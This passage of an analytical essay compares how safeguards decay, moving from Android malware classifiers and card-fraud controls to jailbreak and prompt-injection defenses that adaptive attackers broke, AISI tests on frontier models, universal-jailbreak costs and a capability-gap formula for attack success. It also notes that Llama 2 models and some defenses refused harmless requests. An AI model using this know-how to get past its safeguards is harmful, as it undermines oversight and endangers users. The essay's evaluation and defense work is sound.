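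Few malware authors were probably also trying to beat Drebin, a research classifier, since commercial antivirus products were what protected their victims. The unchanged jailbreak detector that Piet and colleagues tested likewise faced attackers with other targets. Pendlebury and colleagues describe a deliberate attack as "an artificially induced worst-case concept drift scenario," and their Android curves don't include that scenario.

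The labeling method also misses some evasion. All the Android studies counted an app as malware if at least four antivirus products flagged it, counted it as legitimate if none did, and discarded it otherwise. Malware that evaded all or nearly all of the products was therefore labeled legitimate or left out of the data.

Only Dalvi and colleagues could cleanly separate ordinary drift from deliberate evasion, because they simulated the attacker. To imitate drift, they trained filters on the linguistics list and tested them on a different collection of email. These filters did only marginally worse than filters trained on that collection, while deliberate evasion completely defeated the ordinary filter. But switching collections does not reproduce ten years of change, and the Android results show that ordinary drift can do a great deal of damage over a long enough period.

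### How much retraining helps

Kan and colleagues found that retraining Drebin every month on all new apps raised its AUT over four years from 0.50 without updates to 0.79. The retraining required labels for about 201,000 apps, or 4,200 a month. Pendlebury and colleagues cite an estimate that an average company could label 80 apps a day, so few companies could have labeled that many by hand.

When people labeled only the 1% of apps that the classifier was least sure about, about 42 a month, AUT rose to 0.63. That rise was nearly half of what labeling every app achieved. Some maintenance is therefore probably worthwhile even when a safeguard's owner lacks the resources to maintain it fully.

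Over longer periods, even regular retraining didn't stop the decline. Kamol and colleagues tested a method that selects up to 400 apps a month for labeling and retrains on them. Using code contents, it scored 0.96 in 2014, 0.87 in 2016–2017 and 0.71 from 2018 to 2025. The last score was about twice that of their unchanged classifiers over the same period. A second method, with the same number of labels, fell to 0.21, worse than several classifiers that nobody had updated. Monthly retraining is therefore not much of a guarantee unless someone also checks that it works.

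These results may also overstate how well retraining works, because the studies mostly used antivirus verdicts that had already settled. Verdicts on a new app can take about a year to become stable, so a company retraining every month would have to learn from newer, less reliable labels. Banks have the same problem when they learn of a fraud only after the customer complains.

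## Payment-card fraud detection

Banks usually retrain their fraud classifiers every day, but the classifiers can still be weeks out of date because customers complain late. Official statistics on card fraud also help show where criminals go when a new control blocks one kind of theft.

### From payment request to phone call

Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2017), in *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, describe a system modeled on the one their industrial partner uses. The terminal first checks the PIN, the balance and whether the card is active. Simple rules then block obvious frauds, and the bank authorizes whatever passes.

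The system only then compares the payment with the cardholder's history, such as average spending and the location of the last purchase. Experts write some of the scoring rules by hand, such as one that might give a fraud score of 0.95 to a payment made less than an hour after another payment on a different continent. A classifier trained on past payments also estimates the probability of fraud. Investigators then phone the owners of the highest-scoring cards and block any card that a criminal has used. Since the suspicious payment has already gone through, a correct alert mostly prevents further fraudulent payments.

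Investigators can check only a tiny share of payments. The larger of the study's two datasets has 54.8 million online payments over 296 days, or about 185,000 a day, roughly 440 of them fraudulent. The researchers assumed that investigators could check 100 cards a day. A classifier that wrongly flagged 1% of genuine payments would raise more than 1,800 false alarms a day, so the bank ranks payments by risk and checks the riskiest first.

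### How a model goes out of date unnoticed

The investigators' findings are available the same day. Other payments have no label until the cardholder disputes them or enough time passes, perhaps a month, for the bank to assume they were genuine.

To extend an example from Dal Pozzolo and colleagues, suppose criminals use 50 cards a day and investigators find 40 of them among the 100 they check. Then a gang starts a new kind of fraud on another 50 cards a day. The classifier gives these payments low scores, so investigators never phone the cardholders. Investigators still find 40 fraudulent cards in 100 checks, so the bank's daily figures look the same, but the bank now catches 40% of fraudulent cards instead of 80%. That night, the bank retrains the classifier on the investigators' findings, which contain no examples of the new fraud. If customers take a month to complain, the gang can use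 1,500 cards before the bank can measure the damage. In practice some complaints would arrive sooner, but they would give the bank only a partial count.

The researchers measured the effect of this delay by training classifiers on labels of different ages. The table shows the share of checked cards that were fraudulent when most labels took 15 days to arrive.

| Training data | 2013 | 2014–2015 |
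|---|---|---|
| Correct labels for every payment in the latest 15 days | 27% | 31% |
| 15 days of delayed labels, retrained daily | 24% | 24% |
| The first 15 days only, never retrained | 20% | 23% |
| Investigators' findings combined with delayed labels | 38% | 38% |

No bank could have the labels in the first row, but that row shows how much the delay worsens the results. In 2014–2015, daily retraining on old labels was barely better than no retraining. The combined method did best because investigators' findings come from the riskiest payments, the ones the classifier has to rank. But in a similar test with a seven-day delay, a classifier trained only on those findings was the worst at ranking payments in general, because it had learned mainly about the kinds of fraud the bank already suspected.

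If the unchanged classifier's average score is the floor, these figures give the advantage of fresh labels a rough half-life of about 19 days in 2013 and about 5 days in 2014–2015. The 5-day figure depends on a difference of one percentage point, so it could easily be wrong by several days. Some of the advantage may also come from repeated fraud on the same card, which a real bank would have blocked. The researchers removed card numbers to limit this problem, but spending patterns could still identify a card.

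In both periods, the unchanged classifier had about three-quarters of the precision of the one with fresh labels. Performance therefore seems to have fallen quickly but not very far, at least over several months. Customers' habits changed as well as criminals' methods, and the study doesn't separate their effects.

### Chip cards in American shops

Criminals can fairly easily copy the magnetic stripe on a payment card, but not a chip. From October 2015, new rules on who pays for fraud gave American merchants a reason to accept chip cards. *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016* (Gerdes, Greene and Liu, 2018) reports Federal Reserve survey data from the card networks for 2015 and 2016. Remote payments are those made online, by phone or by mail.

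| | 2015 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of in-person spending authenticated by chip | 3.2% | 26.4% |
| Counterfeit-card fraud | $3.05 billion | $2.62 billion |
| All in-person fraud | $3.68 billion | $2.91 billion |
| Remote fraud | $3.40 billion | $4.57 billion |
| In-person fraud per $10,000 spent | $12.17 | $9.34 |
| Remote fraud per $10,000 spent | $15.45 | $18.71 |

Chips appear to have pushed criminals from shops to the internet, but people were also buying more online, which would have increased remote fraud even if no criminal had changed methods.

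Rising sales explain about $0.37 billion, or roughly a third, of the $1.17 billion increase in remote fraud from 2015 to 2016. The higher fraud rate explains the other $0.80 billion. Dividing remote fraud by its rate shows that remote spending grew from about $2.20 trillion to $2.44 trillion. At the 2015 rate, the 2016 spending would have produced $3.77 billion of fraud, about $0.37 billion more than in 2015.

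In-person fraud was $0.88 billion lower than it would have been at its 2015 rate. If displacement caused the entire rise in the remote fraud rate, about nine-tenths of that amount moved to remote payments.

That estimate is probably too high, because remote fraud was already rising before chips were common. Debit-card fraud per $10,000 of payments made without the physical card rose by $6.44 between 2012 and 2015, or about $2.15 a year. If all remote fraud would have followed that trend in 2016 anyway, displacement explains only about $0.27 billion.

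The categories are also a problem, because the networks must have counted some fraud with counterfeit, lost and stolen cards as remote. Such fraud came to $3.43 billion in 2016, more than the total for in-person fraud. Fraud with stolen account numbers, which is typically remote, grew by only $0.58 billion, and rising sales would account for a little over half of that growth.

So displacement was probably between $0.3 billion and $0.8 billion, or a third to nine-tenths of the fall in in-store fraud. Gerdes and colleagues warn against inferring much from two years of data, and think that better cyber fraud techniques also contributed. Comparing merchants that adopted chips at different times would be a stronger test.

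The change was fast, though its exact size is uncertain. In one year, in-person fraud fell by a fifth, though chips authenticated only about a quarter of in-person spending. Fraud also fell on in-person payments made without a chip, from about $12 to $9.80 per $10,000 spent. Perhaps the merchants with the most fraud switched to chips first, or criminals lost interest in counterfeit cards as fewer shops accepted them.

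Britain has a longer record. The *Annual Fraud Report 2026* from UK Finance, the trade body for British banks, shows counterfeit-card losses falling from £36.9 million in 2016 to £4.7 million in 2021, halving about every 20 months. Losses then leveled off and were again £4.7 million in 2025. British cards already had chips, and criminals typically used the copied cards in countries that had not yet adopted chips. The decline therefore depended on how fast those countries switched, and losses persist because some still haven't.

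### Current losses and the share prevented

British card fraud cost £594.9 million in 2025, almost the same as in 2024. Banks prevented another £1.33 billion, or 69% of attempted card fraud by value. UK Finance says banks stopped 70p of every £1 of unauthorized fraud across cards, checks and remote banking. Fraud is unauthorized when someone other than the account holder makes the payment.

The share of card fraud prevented was 61% in 2016 and has risen slowly since. Over the same period, losses fell from 8.4p to 5.7p per £100 spent. Banks kept updating their defenses, so these figures show that defenders can keep up with profit-seeking attackers for a decade, but not how long a fixed safeguard lasts. The prevented share may overstate the banks' success, since a criminal who retries a blocked card could count twice, and it doesn't include the cost of refusing genuine payments.

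Card fraud in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) came to €1.3 billion in 2024, or 0.033% of card spending, according to the European Banking Authority and European Central Bank's *2025 Report on Payment Fraud*. Remote payments made up 28% of card spending but 83% of card fraud. Their fraud rate was 0.091%, compared with 0.007% for in-person payments.

### What criminals did about passcodes

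The EU began requiring strong customer authentication in 2020, which means that a customer must confirm many payments with a second proof of identity, often a one-time passcode sent to a phone. The law exempts some payments, such as small ones and those the bank judges to be low-risk.

Within the area, card payments without this check had about twice the fraud rate of those with it. Fraud rates were also about 17 times higher when the recipient was outside the area, where the check may not be compulsory, than for domestic payments. These comparisons don't prove that the check caused the differences, because banks and criminals both choose which payments to treat differently. Bank transfers with the check had more fraud than those without it, probably because banks apply it to riskier transfers.

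The EBA (2025) concludes that the check still works against the fraud it was designed to stop, but that criminals increasingly target exempt payments or manipulate customers. The evidence on exemptions is weaker than it first appears. Most exempt remote card payments had fraud rates above the 0.033% average for all card payments, but that average includes payments in shops. Remote payments that banks exempted as low-risk had fraud rates of 0.08% to 0.09% in 2024, close to the 0.091% average for remote payments.

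There is better evidence that criminals manipulate customers, for example by tricking people in Britain into revealing their passcodes. Losses there from remote purchase fraud hardly changed between 2016 and 2025, from £432 million to £424 million, but the number of cases more than doubled to 3.2 million, so the average loss per case fell from £300 to £132. UK Finance attributes this drop to passcodes and similar checks, though changes in what people buy online may also have contributed.

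Other criminals persuade victims to make the payment themselves, so checking the payer's identity doesn't help. British losses from these scams rose by 19% in 2025 to £576 million, while unauthorized fraud fell by 5%. In the European Economic Area, manipulation of the payer accounted for 74% of the value of fraudulent bank transfers in 2024, up from 65% in 2023.

Displacement probably does not explain all of this growth. British banks now often check that the name on an account matches the name the customer entered. This helps against scams that redirect a payment meant for someone else, but much less against a fake investment company with an account in its own name. Losses from redirection scams fell by about £21 million in 2025, while losses from the other scams, including fake investments and romance fraud, rose by about £113 million. Even if the full £21 million had moved to the other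 scams, displacement would explain less than a fifth of the rise. Some of these scams also began years before the victims reported them, which makes it harder to link the rise to any recent control.

### Defeated safeguards and displaced attackers

Total fraud losses are not enough to tell whether a defense has failed or criminals have switched to another kind of fraud, because the total can stay the same in either case. A chip that makes criminals give up counterfeit cards is still working even if some of them start using stolen card numbers online, whereas a passcode has failed if a customer reads it out to a criminal.

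The fraud rate on the payments that a safeguard covers is more informative. Counterfeit fraud on chip payments would rise if criminals learned to copy chips, but fraud on those payments would stay low if criminals moved to other payments, where fraud would then rise. A low rate doesn't prove that the safeguard would withstand a serious attack, because criminals may have left before anyone tried hard to defeat it. Similarly, an old spam filter might keep a good record because spammers have moved to text messages.

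A defense can still reduce harm when criminals switch to another kind of fraud. Suppose a criminal makes $100 a day from counterfeit cards and could make $70 from stolen card numbers. If chips reduce the counterfeit income to $20, the criminal switches and loses $30 a day. The chips have worked well, but counterfeit-card figures alone would suggest a loss of $80.

Investors face a similar choice when a trade with low costs stops being profitable. A fund that can no longer profit from mispriced shares in large companies may move its money to shares in very small companies, which cost more to trade. Its profit then falls to what the next-best trade earns after costs.

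Funds that crowd into the same small-company shares reduce one another's profit, whereas more criminals using stolen card numbers don't directly make the next theft harder, although they may prompt banks to respond. British cases of remote purchase fraud rose by 50% between 2023 and 2025. The average loss per case fell from £169 to £132, but if UK Finance is right about the cause, the fall came from security checks rather than competition among criminals.

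## Published jailbreak defenses retested by adaptive attackers

A published defense for a language model has often been measured only twice, first by the developers who proposed it and later by researchers who tried to break it. The researchers usually find it far less effective than the developers did. Banks, by contrast, have years of loss figures for each kind of card fraud.

Some of these defenses are meant to stop jailbreaks and others to stop prompt injection. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in an email, a web page or other text that an AI agent reads for an honest user. Because an AI agent is a language model that can act through tools, a successful injection might make it send the user's files to a stranger.

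### Twelve defenses, before and after

Nasr and colleagues retested twelve defenses in 2025. Developers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of them, but in the retests, attacks succeeded on more than 90% of test tasks against most of the twelve. The success rate against MetaSecAlign, a language model trained to ignore injected instructions, rose from a reported 2% to 96%. Circuit Breakers, which trains models to resist jailbreaks, failed on every test request. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) cites an independent test in which Schwinn and Geisler also reached 100% against Circuit Breakers, after three changes to an attack from the original evaluation.

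The table shows some results for agents running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The fixed attack is a standard template. The adaptive attack is a program that had up to 800 tries per task and revised its attempts based on how earlier ones did.

| Defense | Fixed attack succeeds | Adaptive attack succeeds | Median tries to first success | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
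| Spotlighting (marks which text to trust) | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% |
| PromptGuard (a filter) | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| MELON (compares two runs of the agent) | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |
| PIGuard (a filter) | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

The first row shows how much each defense adds to an agent with no defense. Spotlighting added almost no protection against either attack. MELON and PIGuard stopped the fixed attack completely, but they stopped the adaptive attack on only 11% and 29% of tasks, respectively. PIGuard is the main exception among the twelve defenses, but an agent using it completed only about half as many ordinary tasks, so some of its strength may come from blocking too much.

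The underlying model matters too. With no added defense, OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini resisted the fixed attack every time and the adaptive attack on 25% of tasks. With Spotlighting or PIGuard, it resisted the adaptive attack on about half of tasks. Nasr and colleagues expect that an attack with a bigger budget would overcome it as well.

The study also included a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants and the program both attacked 29 combinations of task, model and defense. On each one, at least one participant succeeded, while the program succeeded on 69% of them.

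Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) got a similar result in an earlier retest, *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*. They built their own versions of eight defenses and tested them on 100 cases with two small models. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than half the time against each defense. One detector flagged 61% of the original attacks, but only 1% of the adaptive ones on one model and 10% on the other.

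The comparison with undefended agents is less clear in this study. With no defense, the original attacks succeeded only 9% of the time on one of the models, so the later rates above 50% mostly reflect stronger attacks. Zhan and colleagues did not report how often those stronger attacks succeeded against an undefended agent, so we can't tell from their results whether the defenses still helped a little.

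### A weak test or a fast decline?

These results can look like very fast decay. MetaSecAlign's developers published it in July 2025, and the share of attacks it blocked fell from 98% to 4% in a retest published that October. With a floor of zero, the exponential formula from the first section gives a half-life of about 20 days.

But MetaSecAlign did not change in those three months. The adaptive attack needed a median of 37 tries to succeed, and it would probably have needed about as many on the day of release. Against the model MetaSecAlign was trained from, the median was 14 tries, so the training slowed the attack somewhat but did not stop it.

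Most of the loss therefore seems to come from weak original testing, which overstated the defenses' strength much as a trading rule's in-sample return overstates what it will earn. Nasr and colleagues noticed no completely new strategy among the program's attacks, which suggests that a capable attacker could have succeeded earlier. But the program used Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is newer than some of the defenses, to propose its attempts. The same attack might have been harder when Spotlighting came out in 2024. Running 2024's best attack tools against that year's defenses would show how much of the weakness was there from the start.

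Overfitting explains only some of these failures. In *Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026), a developer retested two of his own prompt-injection detectors. The first had a perfect score on his own benchmark, but in a set of 50 new documents it caught none of the 30 that contained attacks. Nobody had adapted to it, so this was ordinary overfitting. The second detector caught 19 of 20 attacks until an attacker who knew its design reworked them, and then it caught none. The samples are tiny, but the two failures are clearly different. A larger collection of old attacks might have exposed the first problem, but it would not have exposed the second.

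A better financial comparison for the second detector is a trading strategy whose developer ignored how its own orders move prices. It looks profitable on paper, but the profit disappears with the first large order. Similarly, a defense may keep blocking people who copy old attacks until somebody seriously tries to beat it. How long it lasts depends mostly on when that person starts, and the retests measure only how much work they then have to do.

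Researchers retested published defenses for image classifiers before they retested jailbreak defenses. In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner broke several published defenses against images that attackers had subtly altered to fool a classifier. In a later talk, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini said that one defense from a leading security conference dropped from 92% accuracy to 5% after he changed a single character in the test code. He also said that even the best image defenses improved little after 2020, despite some 9,000 papers on the subject. He could tell within two days whether an image defense worked, but he didn't think anyone knew how to do the same for a language model.

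### Do researchers have an unfair advantage?

Real attackers usually have less information than these researchers had. Zhan and colleagues assumed full access to the internals of both the agent and the defense. Nasr and colleagues gave their program the filters' confidence scores after each try and let their contestants watch the agent's reasoning. Someone who plants an instruction on a web page may never find out what the agent did with it.

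Less access seems to help the defender. Against MELON on one model, the attack program succeeded on 76% of tasks without information about the defense and on 95% with information about how MELON worked. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven defenses against attackers who could only submit text and observe the outcome. On one small model, the success rate of the best attack on each defense averaged 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. On another, the gap was only 11.5 percentage points. These gaps may be too large, because the study ran the adaptive attacks on 40 cases chosen for being vulnerable and the fixed attacks on 420. The studies also used different models and attack programs, so access isn't the only possible reason for the lower rates.

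The number of attempts an attacker can make also matters. In the contest, about 0.2% of submissions succeeded against one version of GPT-5 Mini with a simple defense that repeats the user's request. If a provider noticed 1% of failed attempts and closed the attacker's account each time, an attacker with that success rate would have about a 17% chance of succeeding before losing the account, and would need six accounts on average to succeed. A defense that fails completely in a laboratory could therefore stop most casual attackers if the provider monitors failed attempts.

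*Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues) mentions the view that safety measures that work only with some probability might be good enough. That is more plausible for spam filters than for safeguards against weapon instructions. The paper also points out that many automated graders count any answer other than a refusal as a successful jailbreak, even if the answer is harmless, which would make a defense look weaker in a retest than it is. Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand, so such grading errors probably don't explain much of their result.

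My reading of the access objection would be the wrong way to settle it, so the contest is the better guide.

Its participants did not know which defense they faced, or whether there was one, and they still beat every challenge. Limited access makes any one person slower and less likely to break a defense, but it gives little protection against a few hundred motivated people.

### Controls outside the model

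The defenses that have held up best don't depend on a model recognizing an attack. Progent, for example, applies fixed rules to the actions an agent may take, whatever the agent has read. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) found that Progent cut attack success from 25.8% to 4.2%, and that an adaptive attack succeeded 2.6% of the time. They used one weak model and one handmade attack, so a stronger attacker might still get through.

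*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports more than 20,000 adaptive attacks on nine setups that were supposed to keep secrets. Every setup that relied on the model to protect itself eventually leaked. The only one that didn't leak used ordinary program code to check each answer before the user saw it, and it held through 15,000 attacks. Presumably the developers knew exactly which secrets to look for. Harmful advice has no fixed wording, so the same approach would be much harder to use against jailbreaks.

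Nasr and colleagues left out agents that plan all their actions before reading any outside text, because that design would make attacks fail in most of the chosen tasks. Such agents can't do jobs in which the next step depends on what they read.

### Defenses that update themselves

Two defenses from 2026 write new rules after an attack succeeds, without retraining the model. In *Self-Evolving Defense* (Le, Gondi and colleagues, 2026), a second call to the same model judges each finished task. If the judge finds harm, the system writes a rule and shows it to the model when a similar request arrives. On the model DeepSeek V4 Flash, this cut the success rates of two adaptive attacks from 98% to 17.8% and from 50% to 7.8%. On Kimi K3, which was harder to attack to begin with, the rates fell from 19% and 28% to about 10%.

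Le and colleagues also compared a fixed version of the defense with one that kept learning. One attack succeeded on 23.4% of requests with no defense, 13.4% when the rules stopped changing after the first 100 requests, and 9.4% when updates continued. So the early rules provided most of the benefit. The last two figures include those first 100 requests, when the two versions were the same, so the difference on later requests must have been larger than four points.

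Rules learned from attacks caused some unnecessary refusals, raising the refusal rate on one set of harmless tasks from 0% to 5.1%. The judge is another weak point, because the system can't learn from a successful attack that the judge misses, just as a bank's classifier can't learn from a fraud that investigators never check.

Liang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CAITLYN*, tested their system on 200 new prompt injections. Before any update, 77% to 80% succeeded, about the same as with no defense. One round of updating cut this to about 39%. The success rate fell to between 0% and 4% in three of the nine families of attack but stayed above 80% in four others. The other two never worked, even on undefended agents. The system had access to half of the 200 attacks when it wrote its rules, so the 39% is partly an in-sample result. In a separate test on attacks it had not seen, updating raised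 detection only from 16% to 30%.

Liang and colleagues then gave an attacker the new rules and up to five tries at rewording each of 113 blocked attacks. The attacker got 38 through. The test's rules made escape impossible for another 50, so the attacker succeeded with 60% of the 63 attacks that could have escaped. One more update caught all 38, but it raised false alarms from 0.4% to 2.0% of harmless items, or from 40 to 200 a day for an agent that reads 10,000 harmless items daily. The update had learned from those same 38 attacks, and the attacker didn't get another turn.

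The first round of updating took 77 runs. Of these, 59 produced no rule, and only four rules passed the final checks. By default, the software starts at most ten runs a day, so a similar round would take about eight days in normal use.

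## Safeguards on deployed frontier models

Companies that sell access to frontier models, the most capable AI systems available, usually combine several defenses and fix them when an attacker gets past them. Some of the best evidence on how long these defenses hold comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body whose experts test the defenses by attacking them, often by arrangement with the developer.

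### Ten minutes and seven hours

By December 2025, AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the answers these jailbreaks produced were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards.

Breaking safeguards took more effort than before, though. AISI compared two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests related to biological misuse. An expert needed about 10 minutes to break the older system's safeguards and more than 7 hours to break the newer one's, roughly 40 times as long.

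These figures count the time an expert spends finding an attack that makes the model comply with most harmful requests, but not the expert's years of practice or the earlier attacks the team can draw on. AISI expects a novice would need far longer to develop a similar attack. The figures also don't measure whether the model's answers were accurate or whether a novice could have used them.

The two times also measure different kinds of work. The expert broke the older system in 10 minutes with an attack that was already public, so that figure excludes the time somebody else spent inventing it. The newer system required a new attack and took 7 hours to break. If that attack became public and the developer did nothing, the next person might need only minutes too. To measure how much the time falls, AISI would have to attack the same unchanged system again later, but its published comparison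 is between two different systems.

The time needed to break a model also depends heavily on which systems and requests are tested. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies described one model that took his AISI team about 5 hours to break on biological requests and about 10 minutes on other harmful requests. That thirtyfold difference is nearly as large as the difference between the two releases. Some companies' latest models took about 30 minutes and others about 5 hours. Davies called time a "pretty rough metric," and two systems are too few to establish a trend.

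AISI attributes the improvement mainly to developers' efforts. Several companies gave their models additional training to refuse harmful requests, repaired universal jailbreaks faster, and monitored conversations as they happened. One example of this monitoring is Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check a conversation for harmful content and can block the main model's reply. Davies's team also attacked these classifiers and worked with Anthropic to fix the weaknesses it found.

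More capable models were not reliably better at resisting attacks. In a public competition to attack AI agents, a model's score on a standard capability test explained only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted them.

AISI's newer results mostly concern cyberattacks. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem kept AISI from verifying the final version. According to the security vendor Penligent, OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 reports that AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI fixed these attacks, but AISI expected further testing to uncover similar ones.

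The six hours needed to break a cyber safeguard and the seven needed to break a biological one suggest that an expert could still break the safeguards on some of the best-known products in about a working day. The two times aren't directly comparable, so they don't show that progress has stopped.

Expert hours may also become a less useful measure. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If software does most of the searching, how hard an attack is will depend more on computing power and the number of attempts a provider allows than on how long people work on it.

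### The price of a universal jailbreak

In *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Timm, Struppek and colleagues at the research organization FAR.AI estimated the cost of an attack in dollars. In July 2026, they tested four companies' leading models with 1,000 randomly assembled jailbreaks and 500 that experts helped assemble. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it succeeded more than 75% of the time in at least one of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyber.

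The table shows the number of universal jailbreaks found and the estimated cost of finding one by random search. The $14,000 figure comes from FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

| Model | Random search | Expert guidance | Cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | at least $14,000 |
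| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | at least $14,000 |

A universal jailbreak could still exist despite the zeros. Even if 0.3% of combinations worked, a random sample of 1,000 would miss all of them about 5% of the time. Timm and colleagues also left out attacks that adjust to a model's responses, the kind that defeated most of the published defenses in the retests.

That omission helps explain why they found nothing in GPT-5.6 while AISI reportedly broke it in every round. OpenAI had also patched the attacks AISI reported. GPT-5.6 therefore seems to resist people who reuse and combine known techniques much better than it resists an expert who works on it for a day.

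Timm and colleagues warn that attackers could switch to another model. Someone Fable 5 refuses can try Grok 4.5 instead, much as card thieves moved from shops to the internet. Fable 5's safeguard then reduces harm only to the extent that Grok 4.5 is less useful to the attacker.

### When a newer model is easier to break

A new model can have weaker safeguards than the one before it. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested three Anthropic models on 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, including fraud, cybersecurity and child safety. The attacker was an AI model with its refusals removed.

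All three targets faced iterative attacks, which used the target's replies to revise later attempts, and one-shot attacks, which made a single attempt to persuade the target. Five AI judges from different companies then assessed the apparent successes, and Franco counted only those that at least four rated harmful.

| Share of attempts that succeeded | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
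| Both attacks combined | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Iterative attack | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| One-shot attack | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Iterative attack, when the model replied | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |
| One-shot attack, when the model replied | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |

The combined rate fell by half from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5, then tripled in Fable 5.1. Fable 5 did better partly because it returned no reply to 44% of the attempts. When it did reply, the iterative attack worked almost as often as on Opus 4.8. Not replying still protects against misuse, but it may also frustrate legitimate users if it happens often. Missing replies don't explain the one-shot results, where Fable 5.1 did far worse than Fable 5 even among attempts that got a reply.

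The comparison has a serious weakness, because Franco tested Fable 5.1 some months after the other two and used a newer attacker model. A stronger attacker may therefore have caused part of the apparent decline. Franco replies that a stronger attacker should not make any category safer, yet the iterative attack's success rate on child-safety requests fell from 10.2% on Fable 5 to 5.5% on Fable 5.1. This argument is reasonable, but it can't separate the effect of a stronger attacker from that of weaker safeguards. Franco could separate them by retesting Fable 5 with the newer attacker, but has not done so.

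The ranking also depends on how many of the five judges must agree. If two votes were enough, Opus 4.8 would narrowly replace Fable 5.1 as the weakest model. Fable 5 was the strongest under every voting rule. Franco did not account for the filters and monitoring that surround a model in a real product. These should lower all the rates.

An average over ten categories can hide the result that matters most to a particular user. On cybersecurity requests, attacks succeeded 9.2% of the time against Opus 4.8, 0.3% against Fable 5, and 1.2% against Fable 5.1. On requests involving psychological manipulation, attacks succeeded 45.6% of the time against Fable 5.1.

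Timm and colleagues found similarly mixed results in two versions of Grok. With expert guidance, they found ten universal jailbreaks for biological requests in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5. In the other four areas, they found about as many in Grok 4.5 as in Grok 4.3, or more.

A business that builds a product on one of these models may therefore lose protection when it upgrades, even if no attacker has learned anything new. It can't assume that an estimate of how long the old version's safeguard would last also applies to the new version.

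### Better attackers against the same safeguard

More than half of the successful iterative attacks on each Fable model worked at the first of three steps, and further attempts by the same attacker added fewer and fewer successes. This doesn't show how well a better attacker would do, and attackers' models keep improving.

Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, tested more than 600 pairs of attacking and target models. They measured each model's general capability by its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam. Attack success depended on the gap between the attacker's score and the target's. It was high when the attacker scored higher and dropped sharply once the target scored higher.

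To model this, they converted each score s to ln(s/(1 − s)), which stretches out differences near 0 and 1. If a is the attacker's score and t is the target's, the capability gap is

g = ln(a/(1 − a)) − ln(t/(1 − t))

The median curve across the targets they used for forecasting was

ln(p/(1 − p)) = 1.73g − 0.79

Here p is the share of harmful requests for which the attack succeeds, typically within 25 attempts per request. The result is an S-shaped curve.

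If a target scores 0.80 and never changes, an attacker that scores 0.62, about as high as the strongest in the study, succeeds on about 9% of requests. An attacker that scores 0.80 succeeds on 31%, and one that scores 0.90 succeeds on 65%. The safeguard loses most of its effect as attackers' scores rise, even if nobody publishes a weakness in it or studies how it works.

Unpublished trading strategies may have weakened in a similar way after 2004, as trading became faster and cheaper.

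The decline could be fast. In July 2026, AISI reported that two recent downloadable models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released 4 to 7 months earlier. The lag was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Attackers can cheaply remove a downloadable model's refusals, so about half a year after a frontier model's release, they may be able to attack it with a model that is about as capable. On the median curve, they would then succeed on about 31% of requests.

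That number is only a rough guide, because MMLU-Pro doesn't directly measure skill at cyber tasks, and many of the study's targets were downloadable models without the separate classifiers that protect a product like Fable 5. Panfilov and colleagues also found that an attacker's success was more closely related to its scores in social sciences than in science and engineering. They suspect persuasion matters, which fits Franco's finding that one-shot persuasion separated the three Anthropic models most clearly.

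Heavy safety training can make a model more resistant to attack than the general trend would predict. Four early versions of Meta's Llama resisted attackers much more capable than themselves. The Llama 2 models among them were also known for refusing harmless requests, and later Llama releases returned to the trend. Developers can probably make a safeguard last longer against better attackers, but the model may then refuse more harmless requests.

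The curve differs from AISI's finding that capability hardly predicts robustness. One likely reason is that people carried out the attacks in AISI's competition, whereas Panfilov and colleagues used AI attackers less capable than the frontier models they attacked. They forecast that a person of fixed ability will also become less effective as models improve.

But attackers can improve, because they learn and can use better models as tools. Davies says his team has developed more sophisticated attacks whenever defenders have made progress. The AISI results so far give little reason to expect that new models will soon withstand expert attackers.

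### Patches, bans and a training delay

The repair of Fable 5's safeguards is unusually well documented. Anthropic released the model on June 9, 2026. Amazon researchers found a way past its safeguards that made it identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, produce code showing how to exploit one. After learning of their report, the US government imposed export controls on June 12. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone.

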